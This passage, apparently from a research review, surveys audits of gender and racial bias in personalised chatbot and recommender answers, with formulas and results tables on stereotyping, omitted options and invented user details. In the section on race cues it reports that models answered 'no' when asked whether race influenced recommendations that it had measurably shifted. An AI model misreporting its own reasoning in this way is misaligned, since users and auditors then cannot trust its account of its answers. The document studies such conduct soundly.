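
Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately, along with the range across cues, because gaps in opposite directions could cancel out in an average. The auditor should also check whether the model recognised each cue, and score changes the user requested separately from those the user didn't. If Anna asks for engineering departments where women do well, the auditor should count a different answer from Ben's as a success.

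Auditors need to report the effect through preferences as a separate figure and state which paths they consider fair. Tests with invented users can show how strongly a chatbot responds to interests, but not how much of the gap between real women and men those interests explain. That depends on how many women share Anna's interests and how many share Clara's, which only data about real users can show.

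## What audits of chatbots have found

Outside auditors usually have to invent a chatbot's users, but OpenAI can test ChatGPT on real prompts. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used 1.1 million prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. The paper defines first-person fairness as fairness to the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research had looked at third-person fairness, which concerns people whom a system makes decisions about, such as loan applicants. Tests of loan decisions reveal little about how ChatGPT treats a student who asks it what to study.

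At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the first message of each chat and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They stored the name either as a saved memory or in the custom instructions, a profile that users can write about themselves. Another language model, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of replies, one to a woman's name and one to a man's, and judged whether giving these replies to a woman and a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. The researchers did not tell it which reply had gone to which name. When they included this information, it labeled almost any difference harmful.

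When asked for 5 projects for "ECE", ChatGPT sometimes took it to mean early childhood education and sometimes electrical and computer engineering, and how often it chose each meaning varied with the user's name. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some", so a single prompt is poor evidence of whether a chatbot treats users differently by name.

Chatbots also vary their answers at random, and some random pairs will look sexist. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs that reversed a stereotype from those that followed it:

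$$\text{net rate} = \Pr(\text{pair follows the stereotype}) - \Pr(\text{pair reverses it})$$

Suppose the chatbot chose education half the time for women and men alike. In 25% of pairs the woman would get education and the man engineering, and in another 25% it would be the other way round, so the net rate would be 0. If it chose education for 60% of women and 40% of men, those shares would be 36% and 16%, and the net rate would be 20%.

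Audits that don't account for variation between runs can mistake noise for bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's first job suggestion differed between the male and female versions of matched CVs in about 40% of pairs. But a small check with repeated prompts found no sign that changing the gender made the lists of suggested jobs differ more than rerunning the same prompt did.

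### Low rates on real prompts

Eloundou and colleagues sorted about 30% of all prompts into 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as employment, education, health and travel. They tested six models: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, the older GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2%. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

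The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy, clarity or general quality of the replies. Replies to users with women's names used slightly simpler language. GPT-4o picked the reply to the woman as simpler in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

The reliability of these figures depends on how closely the judge agrees with people. On a sample of 50 pairs, the judge's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating. The correlation was about 0.75 for stereotypes about Black and Asian people, 0.34 for those about Hispanic people, and 0.48 for whether a reply used simpler language. The gender stereotype rates are therefore much more reliable than the finding about simpler language.

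The team also examined four of the models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On selected tasks, including career advice and cover letters, the finished models had rates of harmful stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times lower than the earlier versions. Before this stage, GPT-4o mini answered the prompt "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants when the user was called Melissa, and a remark about chromosomes and genetic algorithms when the user was called Anthony. The finished model told both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

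A rate of one in a thousand is low for any individual, but hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so a small bias that no user notices could still add up. The rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions. This may be partly because OpenAI tells the model that the custom instructions are irrelevant to 99% of requests.

This was a matched audit, so it measured the direct effect of a name. The researchers acknowledge that it can't detect bias that arises because women and men write differently or ask about different things. It also covered only the first message of English-language chats, with names typical of women or men in the United States.

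### Stories about people like the user

When users asked for a story, GPT-4o mini tended to give the main character the gender that the user's name suggested. The judge picked the woman's story as more likely to have a female protagonist in 52.7% of pairs. It also picked the woman's story as containing more of the characters' emotions in 52.1% of pairs, and the man's story as having a slightly darker tone in 51.8%.

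Writing a story with a female protagonist for a user called Maria could be a reasonable adaptation. Many people enjoy stories about characters like themselves, and if the chatbot would otherwise write mostly about boys, matching the protagonist's gender to the user's gives women more heroines. Eloundou and colleagues accept that someone could defend using demographic information when it makes users happier on average.

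But Maria only asked for a story, and the system gave her a heroine based on the stereotype that women want to read about women. The story may be for her son. On the view that systems should serve the preferences users have, the only justification for the match is a guess, since Maria hasn't expressed a preference. On the view that systems should use identity only when asked, the match is a mistake, though she can easily correct it by asking for a different hero in her next message.

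People who want systems to resist stereotypes would probably care more about what a heroine does than about whether her gender matches the user's. Giving a woman a story about a heroine who repairs a spaceship may even weaken a stereotype. Giving women more emotional stories and men darker ones is harder to defend, because it relies on a cliché about what each group likes to read. A chatbot could avoid the problem by varying its protagonists equally for everyone. The differences are small, and for features like these the judge detected contrasts that people often didn't.

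### Where to study and where to live

Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should use a person's identity only on request, and they tested whether chatbots do this. In February 2025 they sent about 120,000 invented requests to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. In one task, a student gave their grades, test scores and preferences and asked for five universities. In the other, a graduate with a new job in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago gave a budget and asked for five neighbourhoods.

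Some requests contained no sign of the user's race. Others signalled it through dialect, through a sport, club or hobby associated with a racial group, or through the sentence "Keep in mind that I am" followed by a race. To see whether the lists followed the user's race, the researchers looked up the population of each recommended place in government statistics and averaged the share belonging to the user's group:

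$$\text{Mean Share}(R, g) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \frac{\text{number of people in } r \text{ who belong to } g}{\text{number of people in } r}$$

Here $R$ is the list of recommendations, $|R|$ is its length and $g$ is the user's racial group. If four universities are 9% Black and the fifth is a historically Black college that is 85% Black, the mean share for a Black student is 24%. Replacing one university in a list of five can therefore change the measure a lot.

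The table gives the results for GPT-4o. Each figure is the average share of students or residents who belong to the user's group.

| Cue | Black users: universities | Black users: neighbourhoods | White users: universities | White users: neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 12.5% | 77.6% | 39.2% |
| Dialect | 9.5% | 12.5% | 78.0% | 38.1% |
| Associated activity | 14.0% | 19.7% | 80.3% | 41.0% |
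| Explicit request | 27.6% | 34.1% | 79.7% | 39.2% |

When users asked GPT-4o to keep in mind that they were Black, the Black share roughly tripled. It also rose, though less, when users only mentioned an activity associated with Black people, such as a sport. Dialect had almost no effect here and at most small effects across the models.

The rise after such mentions is probably larger than ordinary users would see. The researchers chose the activities by asking the models which ones were most "uniquely and stereotypically" associated with each group, then removing unsuitable answers. The test cues were therefore ones the models already linked strongly to race. A student who mentions a less stereotypical hobby might see no change.

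The lists hardly changed when White users stated their race. For universities, this is partly because a share that starts at 78% can't triple. The neighbourhood results are better evidence because the White share started at 39% and had plenty of room to rise, yet GPT-4o gave almost exactly the same figure when White users asked it to consider their race. The models seem to treat White users as the default.

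An explicit request could also narrow the choice too far. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users who stated their race were home to only 7.8% of the three cities' Black population.

The models' explanations also differed. In the neighbourhood requests where only the dialect varied, users had described the same range of transport needs, but the explanations stressed the subway and buses for Black users, bike lanes for Hispanic users and car access for Asian users. Neighbourhoods were "chef-friendly" in explanations to Hispanic users and "foodie-friendly" in those to Asian users. The researchers found these words by ranking terms by how strongly they were associated with each group. Such a ranking always puts some words at the top, even if the groups got very similar explanations, so the examples are suggestive but don't show how common the pattern was.

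After each list, the researchers asked "Did my race influence your recommendations?" and allowed only a yes or no answer. When users had revealed their race only implicitly, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. On average, their denials were inaccurate. When GPT-4o answered no to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were 15.9% Black, compared with 12.5% for users who revealed nothing. When it answered yes, the figure was 35.6%.

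The models therefore reported large influences fairly reliably but often failed to report small ones. Some of the denials may have been true, since an average of 15.9% can include many lists that race didn't affect. But a user who gets a "no" can't tell whether it is true.

### Guesses that build up over a conversation

In real use, cues can accumulate over many messages. Neplenbroek and colleagues scripted six-round conversations in which users mentioned either neutral things, such as bread, or things people associate with a group. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all from 2024.

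A probe of Gemma 2's internal activity showed that the model represented the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases after conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. Even when users had stated their race, Gemma 2 was less likely to name it correctly if they then discussed interests associated with another group.

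One test question asked for a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture". After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama 3.1 wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Adapting the story was suitable because the user had asked for their culture to be included, but the model had only a stereotype to infer that culture from. It could have asked which culture the user meant.

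The team then tried to correct the guesses by changing the models' internal activity while they wrote. A probe learns a set of weights $w$ for each group, which amounts to a direction in the model's activity. Steering adds a multiple of those weights to the activity $h$ at some of the model's layers:

$$h' = h + N w$$

The number $N$ sets the strength of the steering. If a user had said he was a man and then talked about clothing design, the researchers could steer the model back towards "male". With this steering, the model gave the highest probability to the stated group by the end of the conversation in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. If $N$ was too large, the answer consisted only of the group's name.

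Steering mostly failed for users who hadn't stated their group. Steering the models towards "no information" made their answers mention the stereotyped group even more often. Unstated identity is the harder and more important case for a chatbot that is supposed to leave identity out until someone raises it. The method that worked for users who had stated their group also makes the model mention that group more, so it corrects a wrong guess about a man's gender but doesn't ensure that his gender stays out of answers where he didn't want it.

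### Questions with the same right answer for everyone

People have much less room to disagree about whether someone is eligible for a government benefit than about whether a chatbot should suggest different stories or neighbourhoods to different users. If the rules don't mention gender, two applicants in the same situation should get the same answer, regardless of their preferences. A gap between the answers given to women and men in the same situation would be an error even if it came entirely from differences in what they had talked about.

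In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested questions of this kind on Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from a dataset that records each person's gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. They added a new question to the end of each conversation, as if the same user had asked it, and compared the models' answers. A doctor had checked that the right answers to the medical questions didn't depend on who was asking.

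In some subjects, the answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between women and men or between Black and White users. The table lists some differences that held across a whole subject.

| Subject | Differences between users |
|---|---|
| Whether to see a doctor | Older users heard "yes" less often, and Qwen3 told non-binary users "yes" less often than men |
| Eligibility for benefits | Both models told women and non-binary users less often than men that they were eligible |
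| Legal rights | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers than men |
| Starting salary | Both models suggested less to non-White users than to White users, and Llama 3 suggested more to women than to men |
| Politically charged facts | Both models gave women, non-binary users and Hispanic users more liberal answers |

The last row shows how personalisation can go wrong even when it pleases the user. A woman may be more likely than a man to hold liberal views, but whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent doesn't depend on her views.

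The differences were mostly small. Averaged over a subject, the shifts for gender and race were roughly 0.1 or less on a log-odds scale, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" to at most about 52.5%. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. For the medical and legal subjects, Kearney and colleagues chose the questions that each model was least certain about, so their figures for how often answers changed would be too high for ordinary questions.

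The study also wasn't a matched audit. It controlled for the broad type of conversation, but its results don't show whether the topic, the style or an outright statement of identity changed an answer. For factual questions, the fault is harder to fix because of that uncertainty, but it is no more acceptable.

### Salary negotiation

The raise someone with given experience should ask for in a given job shouldn't depend on gender, but whether they would rather have shares or shorter hours is a matter of preference. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) studied both questions with 86,000 queries in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*.

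The first experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice from marketing managers, IT managers and management consultants, aged 35 or 45, who stated their gender. On average, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men. The second experiment, which was preregistered, indicated gender through names and pronouns instead, with 20,000 queries to each of four models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. All four recommended higher salaries to men, but the gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an average across the models is not very informative.

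A woman preparing for a negotiation wants to know what the job is worth. Even if the lower figures reflect what other women in these jobs earn, an answer based on them could lead her to accept lower pay too.

The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate, from parental leave to company shares. An odds ratio above 1 means they tended to rank an item higher for women, and below 1, higher for men.

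| Item | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Higher salary | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Shares or stock options | 0.61 |

Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each item with a traditional caregiver or breadwinner. The more strongly respondents associated an item with caregiving, the more the models favoured it for women, with a correlation of magnitude 0.71. No prompt mentioned children, family plans or what the candidate wanted.

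The researchers consider the objection that the models are predicting real preferences, since women may on average care more about flexibility. They reply that applying a group's average to someone who has revealed nothing about herself is discrimination even if the average is correct. They add that workplaces and expected childcare duties shape these preferences. In research they cite, the gap between women's and men's desire for family-friendly terms shrank when people could clearly see how much long-term pay they would give up. Some of the preference a model predicts may therefore depend on people lacking information that a chatbot is well placed to provide.

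The advice in this study would suit a woman who wanted flexible hours. A man who wanted them would benefit from the same advice, but the models were less likely to suggest that he ask for them. A chatbot could give both candidates the same list of things to ask for, explain how each item affects later pay, and ask what matters to them. The study didn't test whether the gap closes when candidates state their priorities. It also measured only the advice, not whether women who read it went on to ask for less.

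Financial advice can follow the same division of roles. In the examples from *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026), language models more often told men to buy life insurance for their dependants and to invest for retirement, and more often gave women cautious suggestions or ideas for supplementing the household's income.

Born and colleagues' salary results are hard to reconcile with those of Kearney and colleagues, who found that Llama 3 suggested slightly higher salaries to women than to men. The two audits used different versions of Llama, different questions and different cues to gender, and the choice of cue alone can reverse a gap. Born and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence about the four models they tested with their particular prompts, but it does not show that chatbots in general advise women to ask for less.

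### Requests in language more common among women

*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) varied the wording of requests instead of swapping names. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in two styles. One version had more of the features that linguists have found to be more common among women: hedges such as "maybe", questions such as "isn't it?", adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" in place of "I". The other version had fewer of them. The researchers then sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model.

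Replies to messages in the style more common among women generally used shorter words, were easier to read and were less formal. These differences were clearest for emails and job applications. In the summary of *When 'I think' costs you*, Dobson (2026) reported that the style more common among men also produced longer replies, but in the detailed results the word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails.

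Copying the user's style explains only part of this. The features of a request accounted for at most about a third of the variation in the matching features of the reply. Politeness didn't carry over at all, although one set of requests was far more polite than the other. Adding a woman's or a man's name for the sign-off had virtually no effect, so a company that tested its chatbot only by swapping names would have found nothing wrong.

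It is less clear whether the plainer replies were worse. A short, readable email is often better than a formal one, and the study's main measures don't include whether a manager would prefer it. Some of the rewriting also changed the request a little. For example, "Compose an email" became "Let's compose an email together", and the chatbot offered to help and suggested starting with a basic structure, which is a sensible reply to someone who proposes working together. Human raters thought that 57 of 60 rewritten requests still asked for the same task, but they found the rewritten requests somewhat less realistic than real ones.

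The case isn't clearly stereotyping, because a model may react to "maybe" and "I think" without associating them with women, in which case a man who writes this way would get the same plain reply. But women will get such replies more often if they write this way more often. Many users don't choose their hedges deliberately, so their style is weak evidence of how formal they want a job application to be.

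Van Koevering and Field suggest training models to write for the document's reader, whatever the style of the request. That would help everyone who hedges and wouldn't require the chatbot to know anyone's gender. Rewriting users' prompts in a more direct style instead would take extra computation and might override a style that some users want. The researchers also tried steering the small Llama model's internal activity, but the model wrote coherently only within a narrow range of settings.

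### How current the results are

Most of these audits tested models released in 2023 or 2024, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. In OpenAI's results, GPT-3.5 Turbo stereotyped much more than its successors when writing stories, which suggests that newer models stereotype less. But the salary study used the most recent models of any of these audits, and all four gave women and men different advice, so the problem has not necessarily gone away.

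OpenAI still runs its own first-person fairness evaluation, and includes it in the system cards, which describe safety testing, for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A test based on names is useful for comparing one model with the next, but less informative about a chatbot that builds a profile of each user from many past chats, as ChatGPT now does. The audits described here used at most a stored name, a few scripted rounds or one earlier conversation. None followed a student through a year of questions about dance, babysitting and maths homework and then asked the chatbot what she should study.

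## Whether personalised answers fit the person or the group

A chatbot could learn a good deal about a student from a year of chats about dance, babysitting and maths homework. The case for adapting to users depends on the system using such evidence to learn what she likes, rather than relying on what women usually like. Guessing from the group can still be sensible when the system has almost no other information about her.

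### How much a group average is worth

Suppose a recommender scores interest in engineering on a scale where the average user is at 0, the average woman at −1 and the average man at +1. A standard formula, which actuaries use to price insurance for customers with short claims histories, combines what the system has seen of a person with what it knows about her group:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{individual evidence} + (1 - w) \times \text{group mean}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + k}$$

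Here $n$ is the number of observations, such as clicks, and the individual evidence is their average. The group mean counts as much as $k$ observations. The constant $k$ is large when single observations are unreliable or when members of the group are very similar. The table applies the formula with $k = 4$ to a woman whose clicks average +1.

| Observations | Weight on her own evidence | Estimate |
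|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | +0.6 |

A second calculation shows what the system gains by using gender. Suppose that women's true interests vary around −1 and men's around +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that a single click measures a user's true interest with an error whose standard deviation is 2. Dividing the variance of the error, 4, by the variance within each gender, 1, gives $k = 4$. A system that ignores gender would start everyone at 0 and use $k = 2$, because interests vary more across all users than within either gender. The table gives the expected squared error for the average user, and for a woman whose true interest is +1.

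| | After 1 click | After 16 clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Average user, gender ignored | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| Average user, gender used | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| This woman, gender ignored | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| This woman, gender used | 2.72 | 0.32 |

After one click, using gender cuts the average error by 40% but triples the error for this woman. Rich built Grundy on stereotypes to get that kind of early gain. By the sixteenth click, the average gain has almost disappeared, but this woman's error is still about 50% higher than it would be without gender.

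These figures support using identity only on request, because that rule reduces accuracy mainly in the first few interactions. A chatbot can shorten even that period by asking the student what she enjoys. Average accuracy is also a weaker argument than it first seems for people who want systems to serve users' preferences, because a system that makes the right guess for typical women serves this woman worse, based on a preference she never had.

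### Profiles that contain only group facts

Homogenisation means pulling the outputs for different members of a group towards the group's typical member. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured it in seven language models. They had each model predict how 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and attitudes, had answered 55 of its questions. In one version the model had no information about the person, and in another it had a profile with facts such as age, education, occupation and continent.

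Accuracy was the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. To measure homogenisation, the team worked out the typical answers of each group and counted the people for whom the model's answers were closer to these than the person's real answers were:

$$\text{homogenisation rate} = \frac{\text{people with } d(\text{model's answers}, \text{typical}) < d(\text{own answers}, \text{typical})}{\text{all people}}$$

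Here $d$ is the distance between two sets of answers. If the model's answers were as varied as those of real group members, the rate would be about 50%, because each of two randomly chosen members is equally likely to be the more typical one. The table also includes a third version, in which a conversation replaced the profile.

| Model | Accuracy: no information | Accuracy: profile | Accuracy: conversation | Homogenisation: profile | Homogenisation: conversation |
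|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, and those five had homogenisation rates above 50%. The researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to check whether the groups explained this. For all five models and all six attributes tested, the real labels produced more homogenisation than at least 95% of the shuffles.

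Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gained accuracy by sacrificing individuality. But the profiles contained only group facts, so $n$ in the formula was 0 and the best guess was the group mean. A system that always gave the group's typical answers would score about 100% for homogenisation and might still be as accurate as such a profile allows. Because the models had no evidence about individuals, the high rates don't show that they ignored it. The rates do, however, mean that a company can't call an answer personal just because it comes from a user's profile.

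Some results are harder to defend. Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate when given a profile, yet its answers still moved towards the group's. Five models also exaggerated the differences between groups, in one case by 77%, which no weighting of the evidence would justify.

### Conversations instead of profiles

For the conversations, GPT-5 simulated users with the same profiles who asked for career or investment advice over up to five turns. Homogenisation fell in all seven models, but the effect of conversation length varied. In the career conversations, GPT-5.1's rate was still above 80% after three turns and dropped to 24% after five, while Qwen2.5 72B's was still 73% after five.

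An answer can move away from the group's views without moving closer to the person's. Most models were no more accurate with a conversation than with a profile, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were less accurate than with no information about the user. This is unsurprising, because GPT-5 had invented the conversations from facts about the group, without data on what the real survey respondents believed. The instructions also differed, because the model had to tailor its answer to the user when given a profile but answer as if it were the user when given a conversation.

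The team also tested four models on 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of the models gave less typical answers than they did with profiles, but this test measured only the answers' distance from the group.

Survey values also differ from tastes. The questions covered matters such as confidence in elections and whether competition is harmful, which a chatbot rarely needs to guess when someone asks what to study. A chatbot can list five degrees to cover several possible interests, and the user can skip poor suggestions, whereas a survey question allows only one answer. Gender was not one of the six attributes tested. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often recommendations stereotype women, but they are a good reason not to let a chatbot answer on a user's behalf based on her profile.

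Asking a system to consider a user's group doesn't guarantee that its answers will fit the user better. When Ambilduke and colleagues told speech models to adapt to the speaker's age, the models shifted towards answers suited to children, but the shift didn't reliably follow how old the speaker sounded.

### Five hundred answers from one person

A fairer test of whether models can track individuals gives them plenty of evidence about each person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that use a person's data to answer as that person. The researchers gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic choices and other subjects. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for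 a job.

An accuracy of 1 would mean the twins matched their humans exactly, and 0.75 means they missed by a quarter of the scale on average. The correlation measures how well the twins captured the differences between people on each question.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
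| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the 14 demographic facts did not significantly change accuracy, but it raised the correlation by about a third. The models therefore gained a little from the individual evidence.

The models may be only partly to blame. The new studies ranged from luxury goods to privacy, and someone's answers about personality may be little help in predicting what they think of a handbag. Without knowing how well the best possible predictor would have done, nobody can say how much useful evidence the models failed to use. The same difficulty arises with a chatbot's memory. Hundreds of notes about a student's homework and babysitting may contain few observations relevant to her choice of degree, so the number of notes is a poor guide to $n$.

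### Useful options that disappear

A system can also fail to fit someone by leaving out options that would suit her. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models for such omissions with a benchmark called PRISK. They combined 100 requests for advice with 50 invented users, whose profiles covered ten attributes, including age, gender, health and income. For each request, they pooled the options the models had suggested to any user. A language model then marked which options would be useful to each user, and human annotators agreed with about 84% of its judgments in a small sample.

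Without personal information, the models mentioned 81% of the useful options on average. The share fell to 55% when they could retrieve notes from past conversations, 44% when they had a profile, and 40% when they had both. With a profile alone, the share ranged from 34% for GPT-5.4 to 53% for Qwen3 14B.

To find out whether some groups lost particular options, the researchers defined an exclusion indicator $E$. It is 1 if an option would be useful to a user but the answer omits it, and 0 otherwise. They then compared the users who have an attribute with everyone else:

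$$\text{attribute exclusion rate} = \mathbb{E}[E \mid \text{has the attribute}] - \mathbb{E}[E \mid \text{lacks the attribute}]$$

Suppose private tutoring would be useful to 25 women and 25 men, and a chatbot fails to mention it to 15 of the women and 5 of the men. The exclusion rate is 60% for women and 20% for men, a difference of 40 percentage points.

The paper's detailed example is a question about common kinds of side income. Users aged 22 or under tended to hear about online surveys, small digital tasks and virtual assistance, but not about professional work. Women heard more about selling crafts and freelance photography, and less about higher-status work. Users in poor physical health were less likely to hear about consulting, although people can often do it from home.

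These results come from one question. The analysis compared 42 options for each attribute at the 5% significance level, so about two per attribute could stand out by chance. The invented users also differed in many ways at once, so a comparison of women with men could partly reflect differences in age or occupation, which a matched audit would have held fixed. The overall loss of useful options is much better established than the pattern for any one group.

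Personalisation is meant to narrow the options somewhat, and four well-explained options may help more than eight. Annotators rated the answers' usefulness at 4.6 out of 5 without personal information, 4.5 with a profile and 4.3 with a profile and past conversations. But readers can judge only the options they see. A woman who gets a pleasant list of craft ideas has no reason to rate it lower for omitting consulting, so a company that relied on satisfaction scores would hardly notice the omission.

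This supports those who want systems to widen users' options, since the missing options would have been useful to the users as they were. It also complicates the request rule, because users can't easily see this effect. The researchers had models consider, before answering, whether the personal information was necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personal remarks rose from 16 to 91 out of 100, but its answers remained almost as narrow, mentioning only 39% of the useful options, up from 31%.

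### Invented details about users

In the formula, a system's picture of a user comes from her behaviour or her group, but language models also make up details about her. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users, for example that someone was a software engineer, had been rock climbing and owned a cat. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present and describing the user's home.

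Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about users by whether the three facts supported them. In a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was unsupported. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were unsupported. On average, 10.5% of all claims relied on a stereotype, for example that a software engineer has a modern, functional flat. Another 31.1% had no basis at all, for example that a climber was looking for a partner who shared their passion for adventure.

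The tasks encouraged the models to invent details. A convincing job reference needs more than the facts that someone climbs and has a cat, and a user who asks for one may expect the model to fill the gaps. Unsupported claims made up 58% of the descriptions of homes but 27% of the gift suggestions, which could build on a stated hobby. When the researchers just asked the models what they could infer about a user, at most 4.6% of the inferences were incorrect.

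What users told the models about themselves did make some difference, at least when it clearly contradicted a stereotype. A third of the users defied stereotypes, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights. For these users, 37.0% of claims were unsupported, compared with 44.8% for users who fitted stereotypes, and the rate was lower in every model. Stereotyped claims accounted for most of the difference, at 7.6% compared with 12.7%.

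Invented details do more damage if the system saves them and later treats them as evidence. Suppose the woman in the first example has made one click, and her estimate is −0.6. The system saves this guess in 15 notes and counts each as an observation. It now has 16 observations averaging −0.5, and the formula still gives −0.6, whereas 16 real clicks would have brought the estimate to +0.6. Her next real click will also change the estimate much less than it would have without the notes.

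Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot with two invented users. After eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes and had removed almost none. It kept the note "urban professional lifestyle" for one user even after they described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, so the pilot is weak evidence of how fast memories grow in real products.

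A rule against using identity unless the user asks would prevent only some of these errors, because stereotyped claims were about a quarter of the unsupported ones, and many concerned occupations. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as something the user stated, something the system inferred from evidence, or something it generated without evidence. With these labels, the system could avoid treating its own guesses as observations, and the student could delete them.

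### Recommenders and unusual tastes

Film recommenders don't invent biographies, but they can also pull users towards the middle. Ahn and Lin tested five algorithms on the ratings of 5,180 users of the film site MovieLens. They compared the mix of genres that each user liked with the mix that the algorithm recommended:

$$ST_u = D(p_u, \bar{P}) - D(q_u, \bar{Q})$$

Here $p_u$ is the user's mix and $\bar{P}$ is the average of all users' mixes. $q_u$ and $\bar{Q}$ are the corresponding mixes for the recommendations, and $D$ is the distance between two mixes. If the result is positive, the user's recommendations are more typical than the user's tastes.

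The simplest algorithm recommends what similar users chose, as in the toy table. It made recommendations more typical for 94% of users, while a neural network did so for 44%. The effect was strongest for people with unusual tastes concentrated in a few genres, who also got more variety than their histories suggested they wanted. Every algorithm stereotyped older users more than younger ones. Women were more affected under some algorithms and men under others.

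Ahn and Lin measured how far recommendations shifted towards the average of all users, not the average for the user's own gender. Men were the majority in the data, so a woman with typically female tastes could get recommendations closer to what men like. The algorithms tended to amplify majority favourites such as action films and thrillers. That serves her badly, but it is nearly the opposite of assuming that she likes what other women like.

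The unwanted variety matters to people who want systems to widen users' options, because someone who watches only horror films may find a more varied list worse. Adding a few labelled suggestions is therefore safer than replacing part of the list. Reducing stereotyping is also difficult. When the researchers gave stereotyped users more weight in the training data, the neural network stereotyped less, but its accuracy score fell from 0.289 to 0.261. With the simplest algorithm, accuracy rose from 0.239 to 0.251, but stereotyping hardly changed. The researchers also suggest letting users review recommendations that seem stereotyped, with an explanation and a way to correct them.

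## Whether recommendations strengthen gendered tastes over time

A recommender learns from what people watch, and what they watch depends partly on what it recommended earlier. A small difference between girls' and boys' feeds could therefore grow each time the system retrains. Suppose a girl's feed contains slightly more videos about caring professions than about technical ones. A year later it might contain hardly any technical videos, and she might have lost interest in them. The change in her feed is separate from the change in her interests, and much easier to measure.

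A system can repeat a gendered skew without adding to it. Suppose 60% of the career videos that girls watch are about caring professions. The system reproduces that preference if 60% of the career videos it recommends to them are about caring professions, and amplifies it if 75% are.

### Bias disparity

Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, proposed a way to measure amplification. They first divide a category's share of a group's choices by its share of the catalogue:

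$$B = \frac{\text{category's share of the group's choices}}{\text{category's share of the catalogue}}$$

A value above 1 means that the group chooses the category more often than it would by picking at random. They then calculate the same ratio for the group's recommendations and take the relative change, which they call bias disparity:

$$BD = \frac{B_{recommended} - B_{history}}{B_{history}}$$

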